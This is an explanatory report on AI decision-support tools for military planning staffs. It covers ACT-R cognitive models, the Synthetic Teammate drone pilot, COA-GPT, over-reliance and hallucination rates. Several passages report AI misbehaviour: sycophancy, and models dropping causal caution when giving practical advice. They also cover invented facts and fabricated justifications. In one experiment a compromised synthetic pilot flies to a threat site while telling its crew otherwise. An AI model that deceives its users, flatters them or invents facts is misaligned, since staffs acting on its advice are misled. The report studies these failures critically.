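# Language-based and cognitive AI in military decision support: time saved and the risk of over-reliance

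## What are these tools, and what are they meant to do for a military staff?

A military decision-support system is software that gives information or recommendations to a person, who makes the decision. Armed forces use such software to sort intelligence reports, track supplies, draft plans and compare options. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces these systems to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. Newer systems learn patterns from data, and many answer questions in ordinary English. Advocates expect them to take over routine work so that staff officers can think longer about the hard parts of a plan, while critics expect the officers to trust the output too much.

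### From mission to order

A staff is the group of officers and sergeants who plan operations for a commander and keep them running. US Army staffs plan using the military decision-making process, which has seven steps. The Lightning Press, in *Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)*, lists them as receipt of mission, mission analysis, development of courses of action (candidate plans), analysis and war-gaming, comparison, approval, and orders production.

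In an invented example, a battalion of about 600 soldiers learns at noon that it must seize a bridge by dawn two days later. The executive officer, who runs the staff, draws up a timetable, and the staff collects maps, the latest intelligence and a count of working vehicles. In mission analysis, the intelligence officer reads some forty patrol reports and looks through drone images to judge what the enemy has near the bridge, while the logistics officer works out how much fuel can come forward. The staff then develops two courses of action: a direct attack along the road, and a night crossing at a ford upstream followed by an attack on the bridge from behind. In the war game, the officers play through each plan move by move, with the intelligence officer acting for the enemy. They test, for example, whether the ford plan survives if the enemy sends its reserve there. Afterwards the staff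 scores both plans on the same criteria, such as speed, likely casualties and fuel.

The commander makes the choice. In *Field Grade Tales From a Former OC/T* (From the Green Notebook, 2018), a former Army trainer describes the operations officer briefing the results while the rest of the staff hope the commander will not ask for a new plan. Once the commander has chosen, the operations officer sends the companies a warning order so they can refine their own planning, and writes the base order while the others draft annexes.

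All this takes hours that staffs rarely have. According to the US Army lessons-learned handbook *Military Decisionmaking Process*, units short of planning time often skip steps, and a decade of observation in the field and at the Army's training centers showed a significant loss of planning skill. A 2023 successor, the U.S. Army's *Military Decision-Making Process*, again aimed to reverse poor planning trends in exercises. Scott (2024), in *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)*, adds that many battalion planners are young and inexperienced, and that one person often ends up planning the operation with a focus on movement and maneuver. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* reports that division staffs struggle to man their planning cells. For staffs this short of time and people, the appeal of a tool that reads forty patrol reports in a minute is obvious.

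### Where advice ends and a weapon begins

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, sort the tasks that vendors and officials propose for such tools into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction. For the invented battalion, that could mean mapping enemy positions from drone images, generating and criticizing courses of action, and estimating the odds that the night crossing succeeds. The researchers count a case as decision support only if a human uses an AI system to make a decision, which excludes physical control, such as guiding a missile in the last stage of its flight or steering a swarm of drones.

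An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Software that marks a building as a probable command post is decision support if an officer decides whether to fire, however lethal the result. Bad advice from such software causes harm when a person acts on it, or fails to look because the software gave no warning, so the person's judgment of the advice is as important as the advice itself.

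Some products do more than support decisions. Probasco and colleagues describe early demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that would identify enemy units, analyze intelligence, generate courses of action and send commands directly to an uncrewed vehicle. *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College article on AI in military planning, anticipates command systems that propose decisions or even make them. An officer who approves every such proposal within seconds is only formally making the decision.

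### Two families of system

A cognitive architecture is a program that implements a theory of human memory, attention and reasoning. Researchers run it on a task and adjust the model until its performance closely matches that of people. In *Rise of the Machine IQ*, Jontz and Seffers describe how a team at the US Naval Research Laboratory put one such architecture, a variant of ACT-R, on robots. The team wanted machines that could work out what a human teammate was doing and step in before they made a mistake. One of its models simulated how interruptions make people forget a step in a familiar routine, such as taking the card back from a cash machine. In the battalion's command post, a system of this kind might remind the operations officer, after a long radio call, that the fuel annex is still missing.

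Developers train a large language model on text to predict the next word piece, which lets it answer questions and draft documents on almost any subject. The intelligence officer could ask it to summarize the forty patrol reports, and the operations officer could ask for three ways to take the bridge. Wood and colleagues note that vendors advertise these models for concise briefings, draft reports and narrative explanations. However, a language model can produce hallucinations, which are statements that its sources do not support, written as fluently and confidently as correct ones. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns that such models can also fabricate justifications and so make users more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. Researchers have to build a cognitive model for each task, whereas a language model responds to whatever an officer types, including questions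 nobody has tested it on.

### A promise about twenty years old

The hope of freeing people for harder work predates language models. In a speech published as *Systems That Know What They're Doing* (2002), Ronald Brachman called for computers that act on what they know instead of merely reacting to inputs. Brachman directed the information-processing office of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

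Alan Schultz, then director of the Navy Center for Applied Research in Artificial Intelligence, described the aims more fully in *Developing Reasoning Robots for Today and Tomorrow*, an article in *Signal*, the magazine of the military communications association AFCEA. The article dates from about 2006, because the center had then been operating for 25 years and the Naval Research Laboratory's page *Artificial Intelligence* gives 1981 as its founding year. Troops in Iraq were asking for translation devices at the time. Schultz wanted robots that reasoned more like humans, because people would find them easier to work with. He also wanted the soldier to be a supervisor instead of an operator, and said that "a lot of work is really about reduced manning." His example was a drone that needed three full-time staff.

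Schultz was talking mainly about the crews of uncrewed vehicles, so he was not predicting smaller planning staffs. The article also describes future systems that would search databases of past lessons and give planners whatever best fitted the mission. It notes that the difficulty is determining which past case is closest to the present one. Bradley Curran, an industry analyst whom the magazine also interviewed, compared the AI of the day to a spell checker: "It catches a lot of stuff, but it's still stupid." He thought a knowledgeable person still had to decide what was relevant. The young battalion planners whom Scott describes may not have that knowledge.

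Others made similar claims in the years between. Armed Forces Journal's *The Robot General* described Watson, IBM's question-answering computer, as the forerunner of a machine that would converse freely with commanders and advise them as a human executive officer does. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argued in an interview with Breaking Defense that today's huge headquarters are slow "rocket magnets" and that the military must replace cumbersome manual processes with AI to survive.

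Official wording in 2026 is softer. In National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use*, Melissa Johnson, an acquisition official at US Special Operations Command, says that AI should reduce the cognitive burden of mundane work and is meant "to enhance" operator judgment, not replace it. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) similarly describes the Pentagon's wider program, which includes the chatbot platform GenAI.mil, as using AI to streamline routine tasks so that operators can focus on what matters most.

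Earlier articles also talked about burden. Schultz's article discussed information overload, and another piece on his center, AFCEA's *Navy Artificial Intelligence Aids Actionable Intelligence*, opens with weary troops who have too much information. The recent statements no longer mention headcount. Suppose a planning staff of six saves a third of its working time. The six can spend those hours war-gaming a third course of action, or the army can cut the staff to four. Both count as efficiency, but only the first puts more thought into the plan, and the second leaves fewer people to notice an error. Where planning cells are already short of people, the saved time may only make up for the shortage.

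### Trust, reliance and error

People and an AI system working on the same task form a human-AI team, which should be judged by its joint result. That result can suffer if people follow the system too much or too little.

Over-reliance means following a system more than its reliability on the task warrants. A logistics officer over-relies on the battalion's tool if it has misjudged one fuel estimate in four and he still copies its next estimate into the order without checking it. A frequent cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking for oneself. An intelligence officer who normally compares two drone images of the riverbank shows this bias by skipping the second because the software has already labeled the bank clear, even if the label is right.

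Two kinds of mistake can follow. A commission error is acting on wrong advice. For example, the tool lists the ford as passable, the battalion sends its trucks, and they sink. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, such as when a patrol report mentions mines near the ford, the tool's summary leaves them out, and nobody opens the report. Omission errors are harder to guard against because the staff has no statement to doubt.

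Algorithm aversion is the opposite of over-reliance, in that people reject automated advice they should have followed. For example, an operations officer might refuse all of a tool's routes after one bad one, even though they have been better than his own on most days. Sally Cole, in the newsletter *Military AI* (2019), reported a study of battlefield AI that may show something similar. The less competent users, who presumably needed the most help, were the least likely to be swayed by the system's rational justifications, even when the AI was thought to be infallible. If that result holds more widely, warning against over-reliance could harm people who already ignore good advice.

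Calibrated trust rises and falls with a system's actual reliability on the task at hand. An officer with calibrated trust might accept the tool's driving times, spot-check its summaries, and treat its forecast of the enemy's intentions as one opinion among several. The task matters because some things are much easier to predict than others. Probasco and colleagues contrast predictions based on physical laws, such as where a ballistic missile will land, with predictions of what people will do. They liken predicting where the enemy will move to predicting an opponent's next throw in rock, paper, scissors. No amount of data removes that uncertainty, and the same chat window may accept both kinds of question.

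Heavy use is therefore not the same as over-reliance. Handing a mental task to a tool, which psychologists call cognitive offloading, is often sensible, and a rough rule helps show when. Let *r* be the share of a tool's answers that are right on a given task, *L* the loss from a wrong answer that goes unnoticed, and *C* the time and skill needed to check an answer. If a check catches every error, checking is worthwhile when (1 − *r*) × *L* is greater than *C*.

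Suppose, with invented numbers, that in the bridge mission the tool gets driving times right 99 times in 100, an error loses 20 minutes, and a check takes 5. The expected loss from not checking is 0.01 × 20, or 0.2 minutes, which is less than the check takes, so the staff can ask for driving times all day and verify almost none of them. On whether the enemy will defend the ford, the tool is right 6 times in 10, a wrong answer loses 600 minutes to regrouping (leaving casualties aside), and a check by patrol takes 60. The expected loss from not checking is 0.4 × 600, or 240 minutes, which is four times as long as the patrol takes. Skipping the patrol even once is therefore over-reliance in a way that leaving a hundred driving times unchecked is not.

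Counting how often people accept advice also does not show whether they rely on it too much. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. One staff accepts exactly those 90. Another accepts 90 without telling good from bad, so on average it accepts 81 right ones and 9 wrong ones, and rejects 9 that it should have accepted. Both staffs have an acceptance rate of 90 percent, but only the second makes commission errors by accepting wrong advice. To tell the two apart, an observer needs to know which recommendations were wrong.

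No such record exists for much of a staff's work. Probasco and colleagues, drawing on an earlier review, point out that few tactical or operational models outside physics have ever been adequately validated, but commanders receive them anyway.

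## How does a machine teammate built on a model of human thought work?

Cognitive architectures come from laboratory psychology, and the one psychologists use most is ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational). It is associated with about 1,000 scientific publications, according to Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024) in *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood*. The software comes without knowledge of any particular task, so a researcher has to add the facts and skills.

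### How ACT-R chooses its next step

ACT-R has separate modules for vision, controlling the hands, storing facts, tracking the goal, and tracking the current state of the problem. Each module passes information through a buffer, which holds one record, called a chunk, at a time. In the hypothetical example of the battalion that must seize a bridge, a chunk might contain the entries "fuel annex", "not written" and "logistics officer".

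Skills take the form of production rules, which are if-then steps. A rule can respond only to what is in the buffers, so the model has to fetch everything else from memory first. Suppose a researcher models the operations officer as he returns to the order after a radio call:

1. The goal buffer holds "finish the order" and the memory buffer is empty. ACT-R compares its rules with the buffers.
2. One rule fits: if the goal is to finish the order and no item is in hand, then request an unfinished item from memory. Where several rules fit, ACT-R favors the one with the highest utility, a score that it updates from past rewards and the time they took to arrive.
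3. The memory module looks for chunks that match the request and places the most active one in its buffer.
4. The fuel annex is now in the buffer, so a different rule fits, and the model starts typing a message to the logistics officer.

Each rule takes 50 milliseconds by default. The model can apply only one rule and retrieve only one chunk at a time. Random noise in both choices can make two runs differ.

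Memory retrieval takes a variable time, which depends on the chunk's activation. The base level of activation, *B*, reflects how often and how recently the model has used the chunk:

*B* = ln(Σ *t*^(−*d*))

Here *t* is the time in seconds since a past use, *d* is the decay rate, and the sum runs over all past uses. With *d* = 0.5, each use contributes 1 divided by the square root of its age. If the officer thought of the annex 10 seconds ago and 100 seconds ago, the contributions are 0.316 and 0.1. Their sum is 0.416, and its natural logarithm is about −0.88.

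*Understanding ACT-R* (2013) explains that the psychologist John Anderson, who led the development of ACT-R, interpreted activation as the logarithm of the odds that a rule will need the chunk at that moment. On that reading, −0.88 means odds of 0.42 to 1, or a chance of about 29 percent. Context can raise this chance. *Hybrid Personalization Using Declarative and Procedural Memory Modules of the Cognitive Architecture* (2025) gives the full equation, in which total activation *A* is *B* plus a contribution from each cue in the current situation, so the sight of a fuel truck could prompt recall of the annex.

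The retrieval time is *F* × e^(−*A*), where *F* is a scaling factor that researchers fit to data. With an illustrative *F* of half a second, the officer needs 1.2 seconds to recall the annex without a cue, or 0.44 seconds if a cue adds 1 to the activation. If the radio call lasts ten minutes, the two uses are 610 and 700 seconds old, *B* falls to −2.55, and retrieval without a cue takes 6.4 seconds.

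The model may never retrieve the annex. Laird (2022) notes in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* that chunks with very low activation are never retrieved. If the researcher sets the cutoff at −2, the annex's activation drops below it three minutes after its last use, and the model will probably finish the order without the annex. Some runs will still retrieve it because of the noise, so the model predicts how often the annex is forgotten and how much the retrieval delays vary.

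The developers of Soar, the other architecture in Laird's comparison, mainly want capable agents, while ACT-R's developers mainly want accurate models of people. Soar puts no limit on the contents of working memory, and many rules can fire at once to propose and compare possible actions before it selects one. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) describes how Soar opens a subproblem when it cannot choose, and can store the solution as a new rule. Laird writes that the unlimited memory can make complex agents easier to build but makes Soar less likely to reproduce human short-term memory. A designer who wants to predict when a busy officer will miss a step therefore has reason to choose ACT-R.

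### What human limits are good for

One reason to build forgetting into a machine is to predict what people will forget. The Naval Research Laboratory's model of interruptions omits the same steps that people forget, so it could help time a reminder to the officer. The reminder software can still keep its own complete checklist.

Training is another reason to model a machine teammate on human thought. Cooke and Myers (2009), in *Cognitive Coordination on the Network Centric Battlefield*, wanted a software substitute for a human crew member. They point out that a chess program may beat a master, but no master would mistake it for a person. A trainee who practices with a partner that reads and answers instantly may learn a rhythm that fails with real colleagues. A software partner also varies less than a volunteer, so researchers can change one thing about a team at a time.

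Neither reason justifies forgetting in a tool that gives advice. A tool that forgot a minefield because nobody had mentioned it for three minutes would be dangerous.

It is also uncertain how well these models predict an individual. Stocco and colleagues found that none of 15 ACT-R journal papers from the previous two years evaluated its model by likelihood, which measures how plausible the observed data are under the model. Researchers relied on correlations and average squared errors instead, and they rarely fitted a model to one person. With these measures, a few extreme observations can distort the fitted values because ACT-R's equations are nonlinear. A model that matches the average delay of twenty officers might send its reminder too late for one of them.

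### One message through the synthetic pilot

The US Air Force Research Laboratory used ACT-R to build the Synthetic Teammate, a software pilot for a simulated drone. It worked with two people, a navigator who planned the route and passed on speed and altitude limits, and a photographer who operated the camera. All three communicated by text chat. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, call the pilot one of the largest cognitive models ever built, with 2,400 production rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words.

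The navigator might write that the next waypoint is TKE, that it is a target, and that airspeed must stay between 50 and 200. In the design Cooke and Myers describe, the language component reads this message one word at a time. Each word activates the grammatical patterns it could belong to, and context helps select among them. The program chooses the best fit immediately and, if a later word does not fit, adjusts its interpretation without starting over.

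The interpretation then goes to the situation component, which keeps a running record of the aircraft's state and what the crew has said. This component links the name TKE to a particular waypoint and stores the waypoint's speed limits. Without that link, the pilot could parse the sentence but would have no destination.

Next, the task component reads the name of the waypoint queued on the screen, finds that it isn't TKE, and enters TKE with the mouse. It handles speed, altitude and course the same way, checking the current setting, obtaining the desired one, and changing the setting if the two differ. When the desired value is in neither memory nor the display, the pilot has to get it from a teammate.

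Suppose the photographer has not yet given an altitude for TKE. The component that writes replies considers a set of possible messages and sends the one that least violates a ranked list of constraints. Events in the situation record can change the ranking, so the pilot might ask for an altitude now and, once the photographer has a good picture, report that it is moving on.

Before any trial with a human crew, Cooke and Myers compared the task component with five people, each of whom adjusted airspeed, course, altitude and waypoint twenty times. The model came close to their timing between mouse clicks, and its number of actions per setting differed from theirs by 1.84 (root mean square). This comparison tested how the model used the controls. There was less reason to consider its conversation human-like, because the developers had relaxed the psychological constraints on the reply component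 to get a complete system running.

### Thirty teams and three kinds of pilot

Cooke and colleagues then compared three kinds of pilot across 30 teams, each of which flew five missions of up to 40 minutes. In ten teams, the pilot was the ACT-R model. In another ten, it was a volunteer who was as new to the task as the rest of the crew. In the last ten, a trained member of the research team played an expert pilot, following a script and asking the others for information at the right moments. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018, *Human Factors*) reports the results.

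Each team began a mission with 1,000 points and lost some for alarms, warnings, missed targets and a slow rate of good photographs. Target processing efficiency also started at 1,000. It fell by one point for every second the drone spent inside a target's radius, and by 200 for a bad or missed photograph. The averages below come from Cooke and colleagues.

| Measure | Synthetic pilot | Novice human pilot | Expert pilot |
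|---|---|---|---|
| Team mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Target processing efficiency | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Status updates within the team | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The synthetic teams had higher mission scores than the novice teams, but chance could explain the difference (*p* = 0.178), so McNeese and colleagues describe the two as performing equally well. That reading is generous, because with only ten teams of each kind the experiment could have missed a real difference in either direction. In four of the 50 missions with the synthetic pilot, the software stopped interacting with its teammates even when they wrote to it clearly and on time. The researchers treated those scores as missing and filled them in with statistical estimates, but a commander would count those missions as failures.

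The synthetic teams' mission scores also fell between the first mission and the fifth. The fifth mission had more targets, which may account for some of the drop, but the novice teams' scores did not change significantly over the same missions.

In 120 test runs with simple software partners, the model's own score as pilot had averaged 889, well above the human novices. With people in the crew, it averaged 608. The model could evidently fly the drone, so the drop suggests that it had trouble working with human teammates.

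Effective teams also volunteered information before anyone asked for it, which researchers call pushing information; asking a teammate for it is called pulling. Teams with the expert pilot exchanged the most status updates, and teams with the synthetic pilot the fewest. Over the five missions, novice teams roughly halved their questions about one another's status, from 14.2 to 7.4, which is consistent with teammates learning what the others need. Synthetic teams asked 5.5 such questions in the first mission and 5.8 in the last. They communicated less overall, and they asked for information more than they gave it.

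*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) attributes this to the pilot's design. The pilot could communicate and had a record of its own needs, but it did not anticipate its teammates' needs in time. A planning tool with the same fault might give the operations officer the depth of a ford when asked but fail to mention that the river is rising.

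### Rigid and flexible coordination

Demir and colleagues also examined the rhythm of the conversation. They recorded which crew members sent a message in each minute of a mission and looked for patterns that recurred later. Their index, called determinism, is the percentage of recurring points that belong to longer repeated sequences. It ranges from 0 for a conversation that never repeats itself to 100 for one that repeats perfectly.

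In three sample teams, determinism was 52 percent with the synthetic pilot, 47 percent with the expert and 34 percent with the novice. Demir and colleagues call the first pattern rigid, the second metastable and the third unstable. A metastable team keeps to a routine but can leave it when something changes. In this task's routine, the navigator announced a target, the pilot and photographer agreed on speed and altitude, and the photographer confirmed the picture. A team without the routine wastes time at every target, while a team that cannot depart from it copes badly when a new target appears mid-mission.

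The expert teams did best, but their pilot was also the most skilled, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the rhythm from that of the pilot's skill. In the sample synthetic team, high determinism partly reflected stretches when all three members were silent, so it is not a sign of discipline either.

Some of the stiffness may have come from the humans. In an earlier experiment with 20 teams, every pilot was a person, but the researchers told half the teams that theirs was a computer. Demir and colleagues report that those teams communicated more predictably and processed targets less efficiently. In the fuller analysis in the 2016 report, both groups sent about the same number of messages, and those who had heard that the pilot was a computer rated it more highly as a team member. These results do not support the preliminary impression in Cooke and Myers (2013), *Issues Relevant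 for Synthetic Teammate*, that people ignored the supposed machine and wrote to it tersely. When the researchers asked afterwards, 90 percent of those told that the pilot was a computer said they had suspected a human, although the wording of the question invited that answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how people treat a real machine.

A third experiment bears more directly on misplaced trust. In 20 teams, a trained experimenter played the synthetic pilot and imitated its limited language. Each team flew ten missions while the researchers introduced faults. With practice, teams overcame more of the display failures, but they overcame fewer of the failures in which the pilot misunderstood a message or did not anticipate a need. In the last mission, a simulated cyberattack made the pilot fly to a known threat site while claiming otherwise, and the teams handled this poorly.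 The attack came only in the busiest mission, so workload may explain part of the result. But the attack was also harder to notice than a blank display, because the crew could discover it only by doubting what their teammate told them.

### Why the approach stayed narrow

The synthetic pilot worked with people only after the researchers taught them how to write to it. Cooke and colleagues gave the navigators and photographers message templates and asked them to avoid abbreviations and spelling mistakes. They warned that "A" could mean airspeed or altitude, and that the pilot would probably not recognize "haere" as a misspelling of the waypoint H-area. If the photographer's request for more altitude arrived between two messages from the navigator, the pilot might apply it to the wrong waypoint. Demir and colleagues add that ambiguous messages sometimes made the software malfunction.

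The same 2016 report lists handling misspelled input among the model's achievements, so the language component tolerated some errors. It tolerated too few for free conversation, and the researchers worked around the problem to study teamwork. The templates ruled out the clipped style that soldiers use when writing under time pressure.

The other obstacle was the work of building the model. Developers had to analyze the pilot's job, divide it into goals and write the production rules. They were also using ACT-R beyond its original purpose of modeling small laboratory tasks. Calculating activation for thousands of words overwhelmed ordinary computers, so the team attached a separate database. In 2009, Cooke and Myers expected trials with human crews to begin that summer. Their funding ended early, and the simulation software later needed a complete rewrite. The final report on the trials is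 dated May 2016 and covers one crew position in one simulated task. Modeling a planning staff would take comparable work for intelligence, logistics and every other section.

Large language models have since removed much of the language problem, because they can process abbreviations and misspellings without hand-written grammar. Some current work therefore keeps the language model and borrows parts of the older architectures. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* traces several of these mechanisms and argues that ACT-R's memory solves the problems of limited access and choosing what is worth doing, rather than storage in general. By that standard, saving a chatbot's old conversations provides storage but does not solve those two problems.

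*Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) adapts the activation formula to decide which stored items a language model should see. Its base score is

*B* = ln(*n* + 1) − *d* × ln(Δ*t* + 1) + *β* × *κ*

where *n* is the number of successful uses, Δ*t* is the time since a qualifying use, *κ* is the item's salience (how much it stands out) and *β* is the weight that salience receives. This is simpler than ACT-R's version, because it does not track the age of every use. If Δ*t* runs from the latest use, a fact used 10 and 100 seconds ago scores the same as one used 10 and 11 seconds ago, whereas ACT-R gives them −0.88 and −0.48. The paper calls the formula an engineering approximation and does not claim that it matches human cognition.

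A tool modeled on human memory can also share its blind spots. Suppose the battalion's tool ranks patrol reports this way, with *d* = 0.5 and no weight on salience. A report on road conditions that the staff has used 40 times, most recently a minute ago, has a base score of about 1.7. A report of mines near the ford, used once two days ago, scores about −5.3. The paper's full score adds terms for relevance to the question and authority of the source, which could lift the mines report to the top, but only if the weights are set well. The paper also recommends that each term's contribution be auditable, which would let a tester see why the mines report ranked last.

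## How do language-model tools produce military advice, and where does it go wrong?

A language model receives one long text, the prompt, and continues it. It has no separate modules for goals, facts and skills, as ACT-R does. When the battalion's operations officer types "Give me three ways to take the bridge by dawn, best first", the software around the model has to add everything else that bears on the answer, such as where the companies are and how high the river is. The software then turns the model's continuation into a plan on a screen.

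COA-GPT, an experimental planner from the US Army Research Laboratory, is a convenient example because its developers published the instructions they gave the model. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a version that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. A commander describes a mission, receives several courses of action, picks one, and asks for changes in plain English.

### What goes into the prompt

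In the fixed part of COA-GPT's prompt, the developers tell the model that it assists military commanders and that every friendly unit needs an order. They allow only two kinds of order: move to a map coordinate and fight anything on the way, or engage a particular enemy unit. They also include only five sentences of doctrine, which list six forms of maneuver (including envelopment and frontal attack), four offensive tasks and three defensive tasks, but define none of them. The model has to rely on its training for what an envelopment involves.

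The rest of the prompt describes the mission. In the published test, it contained a one-sentence objective, the coordinates of four bridges, and the type and exact position of all 16 friendly and 17 enemy units. A second version, which used GPT-4-Vision, also received a satellite image with the forces drawn on it.

If the prompt leaves something out, the plan won't account for it unless the model guesses it. In the battalion's case, an officer who forgets to mention that one company has marched for thirty hours will get a plan that treats the company as fresh. A question can also contain a mistake. If he asks how to exploit the enemy's withdrawal from the ford when the enemy has not withdrawn, the model may well plan the pursuit. In *HalluScore* (2026), a test of factual questions in Arabic, questions with a false premise led every model to give invented answers.

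Many tools search a document store before prompting the model, a step called retrieval, because forty patrol reports and a shelf of manuals are a lot to paste into every prompt. A common method splits the documents into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and adds to the prompt the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. The 2024 version of COA-GPT did not use retrieval because its doctrine was short enough to include in full.

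Retrieval fails when the right report is not in the database, or when an outdated one matches the question better. For example, a three-week-old engineer survey headed "Depth of ford" resembles the question "How deep is the ford?" more closely than this morning's note that the river has carried off a marker post. Unless the software has some rule that favors recent reports, it will miss the note and give the officer a correct summary of the outdated survey.

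### From words to orders

To write its answer, the model gives every possible next word piece a score, *z*, and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

The setting *T*, called temperature, controls how often the model departs from its top choice. The software draws one piece at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose the text so far is "The ford is", and the only possible continuations are "passable", with a score of 2, and "flooded", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "passable" 73 percent of the time and "flooded" 27 percent. At 0.5, the split is 88 to 12. Two officers who ask the same question can therefore get opposite answers. No step checks the sentence against the actual state of the river, so the same process produces both true statements and hallucinations.

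COA-GPT must return each plan as JSON, a format with labeled fields that other software can read. The first field is an overview that must explain why the plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable from the others. The last field contains the order for each unit. If the model fills in the fields in sequence, it writes that the plan is feasible before it has given any unit an order, and no calculation of time or distance supports the claim.

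The tidy format can also hide mistakes. In the sample plan that Goecks and Waytowich put in the prompt, one unit receives a "move" command, which is not one of the two permitted orders. The entry for an aviation unit contains an order addressed to the mechanized infantry. Both lines would pass a check limited to whether the fields were filled correctly. The paper does not trace any failure to these errors, but a staff officer skimming sixteen such lines could easily miss one.

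A model's numbers can be misleading in a similar way. If the operations officer asks how likely the night crossing is to succeed, the model can write "73 percent" the same way it writes "passable", one piece at a time. The figure looks calculated even though nobody calculated it. A ranking of plans has the same problem unless the tool scores each plan on stated criteria or runs it in a simulation. COA-GPT runs its simulation only after the commander has approved the final plan, whereas the Army's own process puts the war game before the choice.

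### Revision by conversation

The commander revises a COA-GPT plan by typing what should change, and the model writes a new version. Goecks and Waytowich used the same two instructions for every plan. The first was for both friendly aviation units to attack the enemy aircraft. The second was to send the scout alone to one bridge and split the remaining ground forces between the two enemy artillery units. In the example they show, the model followed both.

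Following a commander's instructions is useful when the commander is right. The researchers wrote two sensible instructions, so the test doesn't show how the model responds to a bad one, and the published prompt contains no instruction to object. Language models also tend to be sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. One likely cause is training on human ratings, because people tend to rate answers that match their expectations more highly than accurate ones. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) cites evidence for this from Sharma and colleagues, then tests four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, for a related fault.

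Okumura wrote six business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the data could not show that one caused the other. When he asked for an academic assessment, the models pointed this out in 91.7 to 100 percent of trials. When he asked for practical advice on the same data, they did so in 6.7 to 18.3 percent. In a military equivalent, a staff might notice fewer ambushes on days when its drones fly. If an officer asks a model how to use this finding, it will probably recommend more flights without mentioning that clear weather may explain both.

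A follow-up asking each model to reconsider its judgment "from the perspective of causal relationships" brought the caution back in 71.4 to 100 percent of cases. Okumura concludes that the models can still express the caution but that practical requests suppress it. But the follow-up also hints at the answer he wanted, so part of the recovery may again be sycophancy. Either way, a staff could routinely add this one-sentence request.

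### COA-GPT against a game opponent

The 2024 test took place in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game that Army researchers had modified so that its units behaved roughly like tanks, mechanized infantry and aircraft. The friendly force had to cross a river, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. Goecks and Waytowich scored each battle as follows:

score = 10 × (bridge crossings + enemy units destroyed − retreats over a bridge − friendly units lost)

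They generated five plans with each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. They compared the results with published results from programs that had learned the scenario by trial and error. The strongest of those programs had needed 112,000 simulated battles. A human expert also played the scenario 15 times.

Without human feedback, the text-only version of COA-GPT had a higher average score than all of the trained programs. After feedback, the best version scored within 3.4 percent of the human expert. COA-GPT produced a plan in seconds, or in a few minutes if a commander revised it. But it lost more friendly units than the other methods, even after feedback. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this is because it gave each unit one order at the start, while the expert and the trained programs could react throughout the battle.

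The score partly hides those losses because trading one friendly unit for one enemy unit leaves it unchanged, though few commanders would call that trade neutral. The 50 runs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the game is mostly deterministic and nearly all the variation came from five plans. The feedback contained real tactical ideas, such as targeting the artillery, so the people who wrote it deserve some of the credit for the improvement.

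The test is very weak evidence about real staffs, because no staff took part. The human expert steered units with a mouse and keyboard and never wrote a plan. COA-GPT received the exact position of every enemy unit, which the battalion's intelligence officer would be trying to work out from forty incomplete reports. The enemy ground forces moved to fixed positions and defended them, and the aircraft flew a fixed patrol, whereas a real enemy might send its reserve to the ford. Goecks and Waytowich leave an opponent with its own intentions and strategies for future work.

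By July 2026 the Army Research Laboratory had taken COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California. According to the laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), leaders at several levels of command can now show the system what they intend by drawing on a shared map. Researchers can also swap individual components without rebuilding the rest, so the 2024 scores, which belong to GPT-4 models, may not describe the current system. The laboratory promises to cut planning "from days or hours to seconds," but its announcement came out five days before the exercise ended and includes no measurements of speed, plan quality or errors. Whether such a tool saves a staff time overall depends on the work required before and after it generates a plan.

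The map interface does address a known weakness in handling graphics. In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) adapted Palantir's commercial AI platform to write courses of action for a battalion. They trained a model further on manuals and other military documents, then tested it on scenarios written by senior military professionals. It produced workable plans for some scenarios, but it also misread data, gave inconsistent outputs and, most notably, could not properly integrate graphics. A battalion plan consists largely of symbols on a map, so a tool limited to text leaves much of the job to the staff.

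Other developers now test plans in simulation before anyone chooses one. *IFPV* (2026) describes a planner in which several language-model agents draft a plan and a simulated opponent then attacks it. Compared with a model that writes a plan in one step, the system raised mission success by 19.4 percent and cut average operational cost by 41.7 percent. Those figures also come from a simulation, but testing plans this way at least lets staff inspect the basis for each plan's rank.

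### How often do models invent facts?

Kane and Chaudhry (August 2026) warned in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that frontier models hallucinate on roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions and invent answers about nonexistent things up to 94 percent of the time. Both figures come from the benchmark *HalluLens* (April 2025), which tested models from the GPT-4o, Claude, Llama and Qwen families of the time, so they do not describe the frontier models of August 2026.

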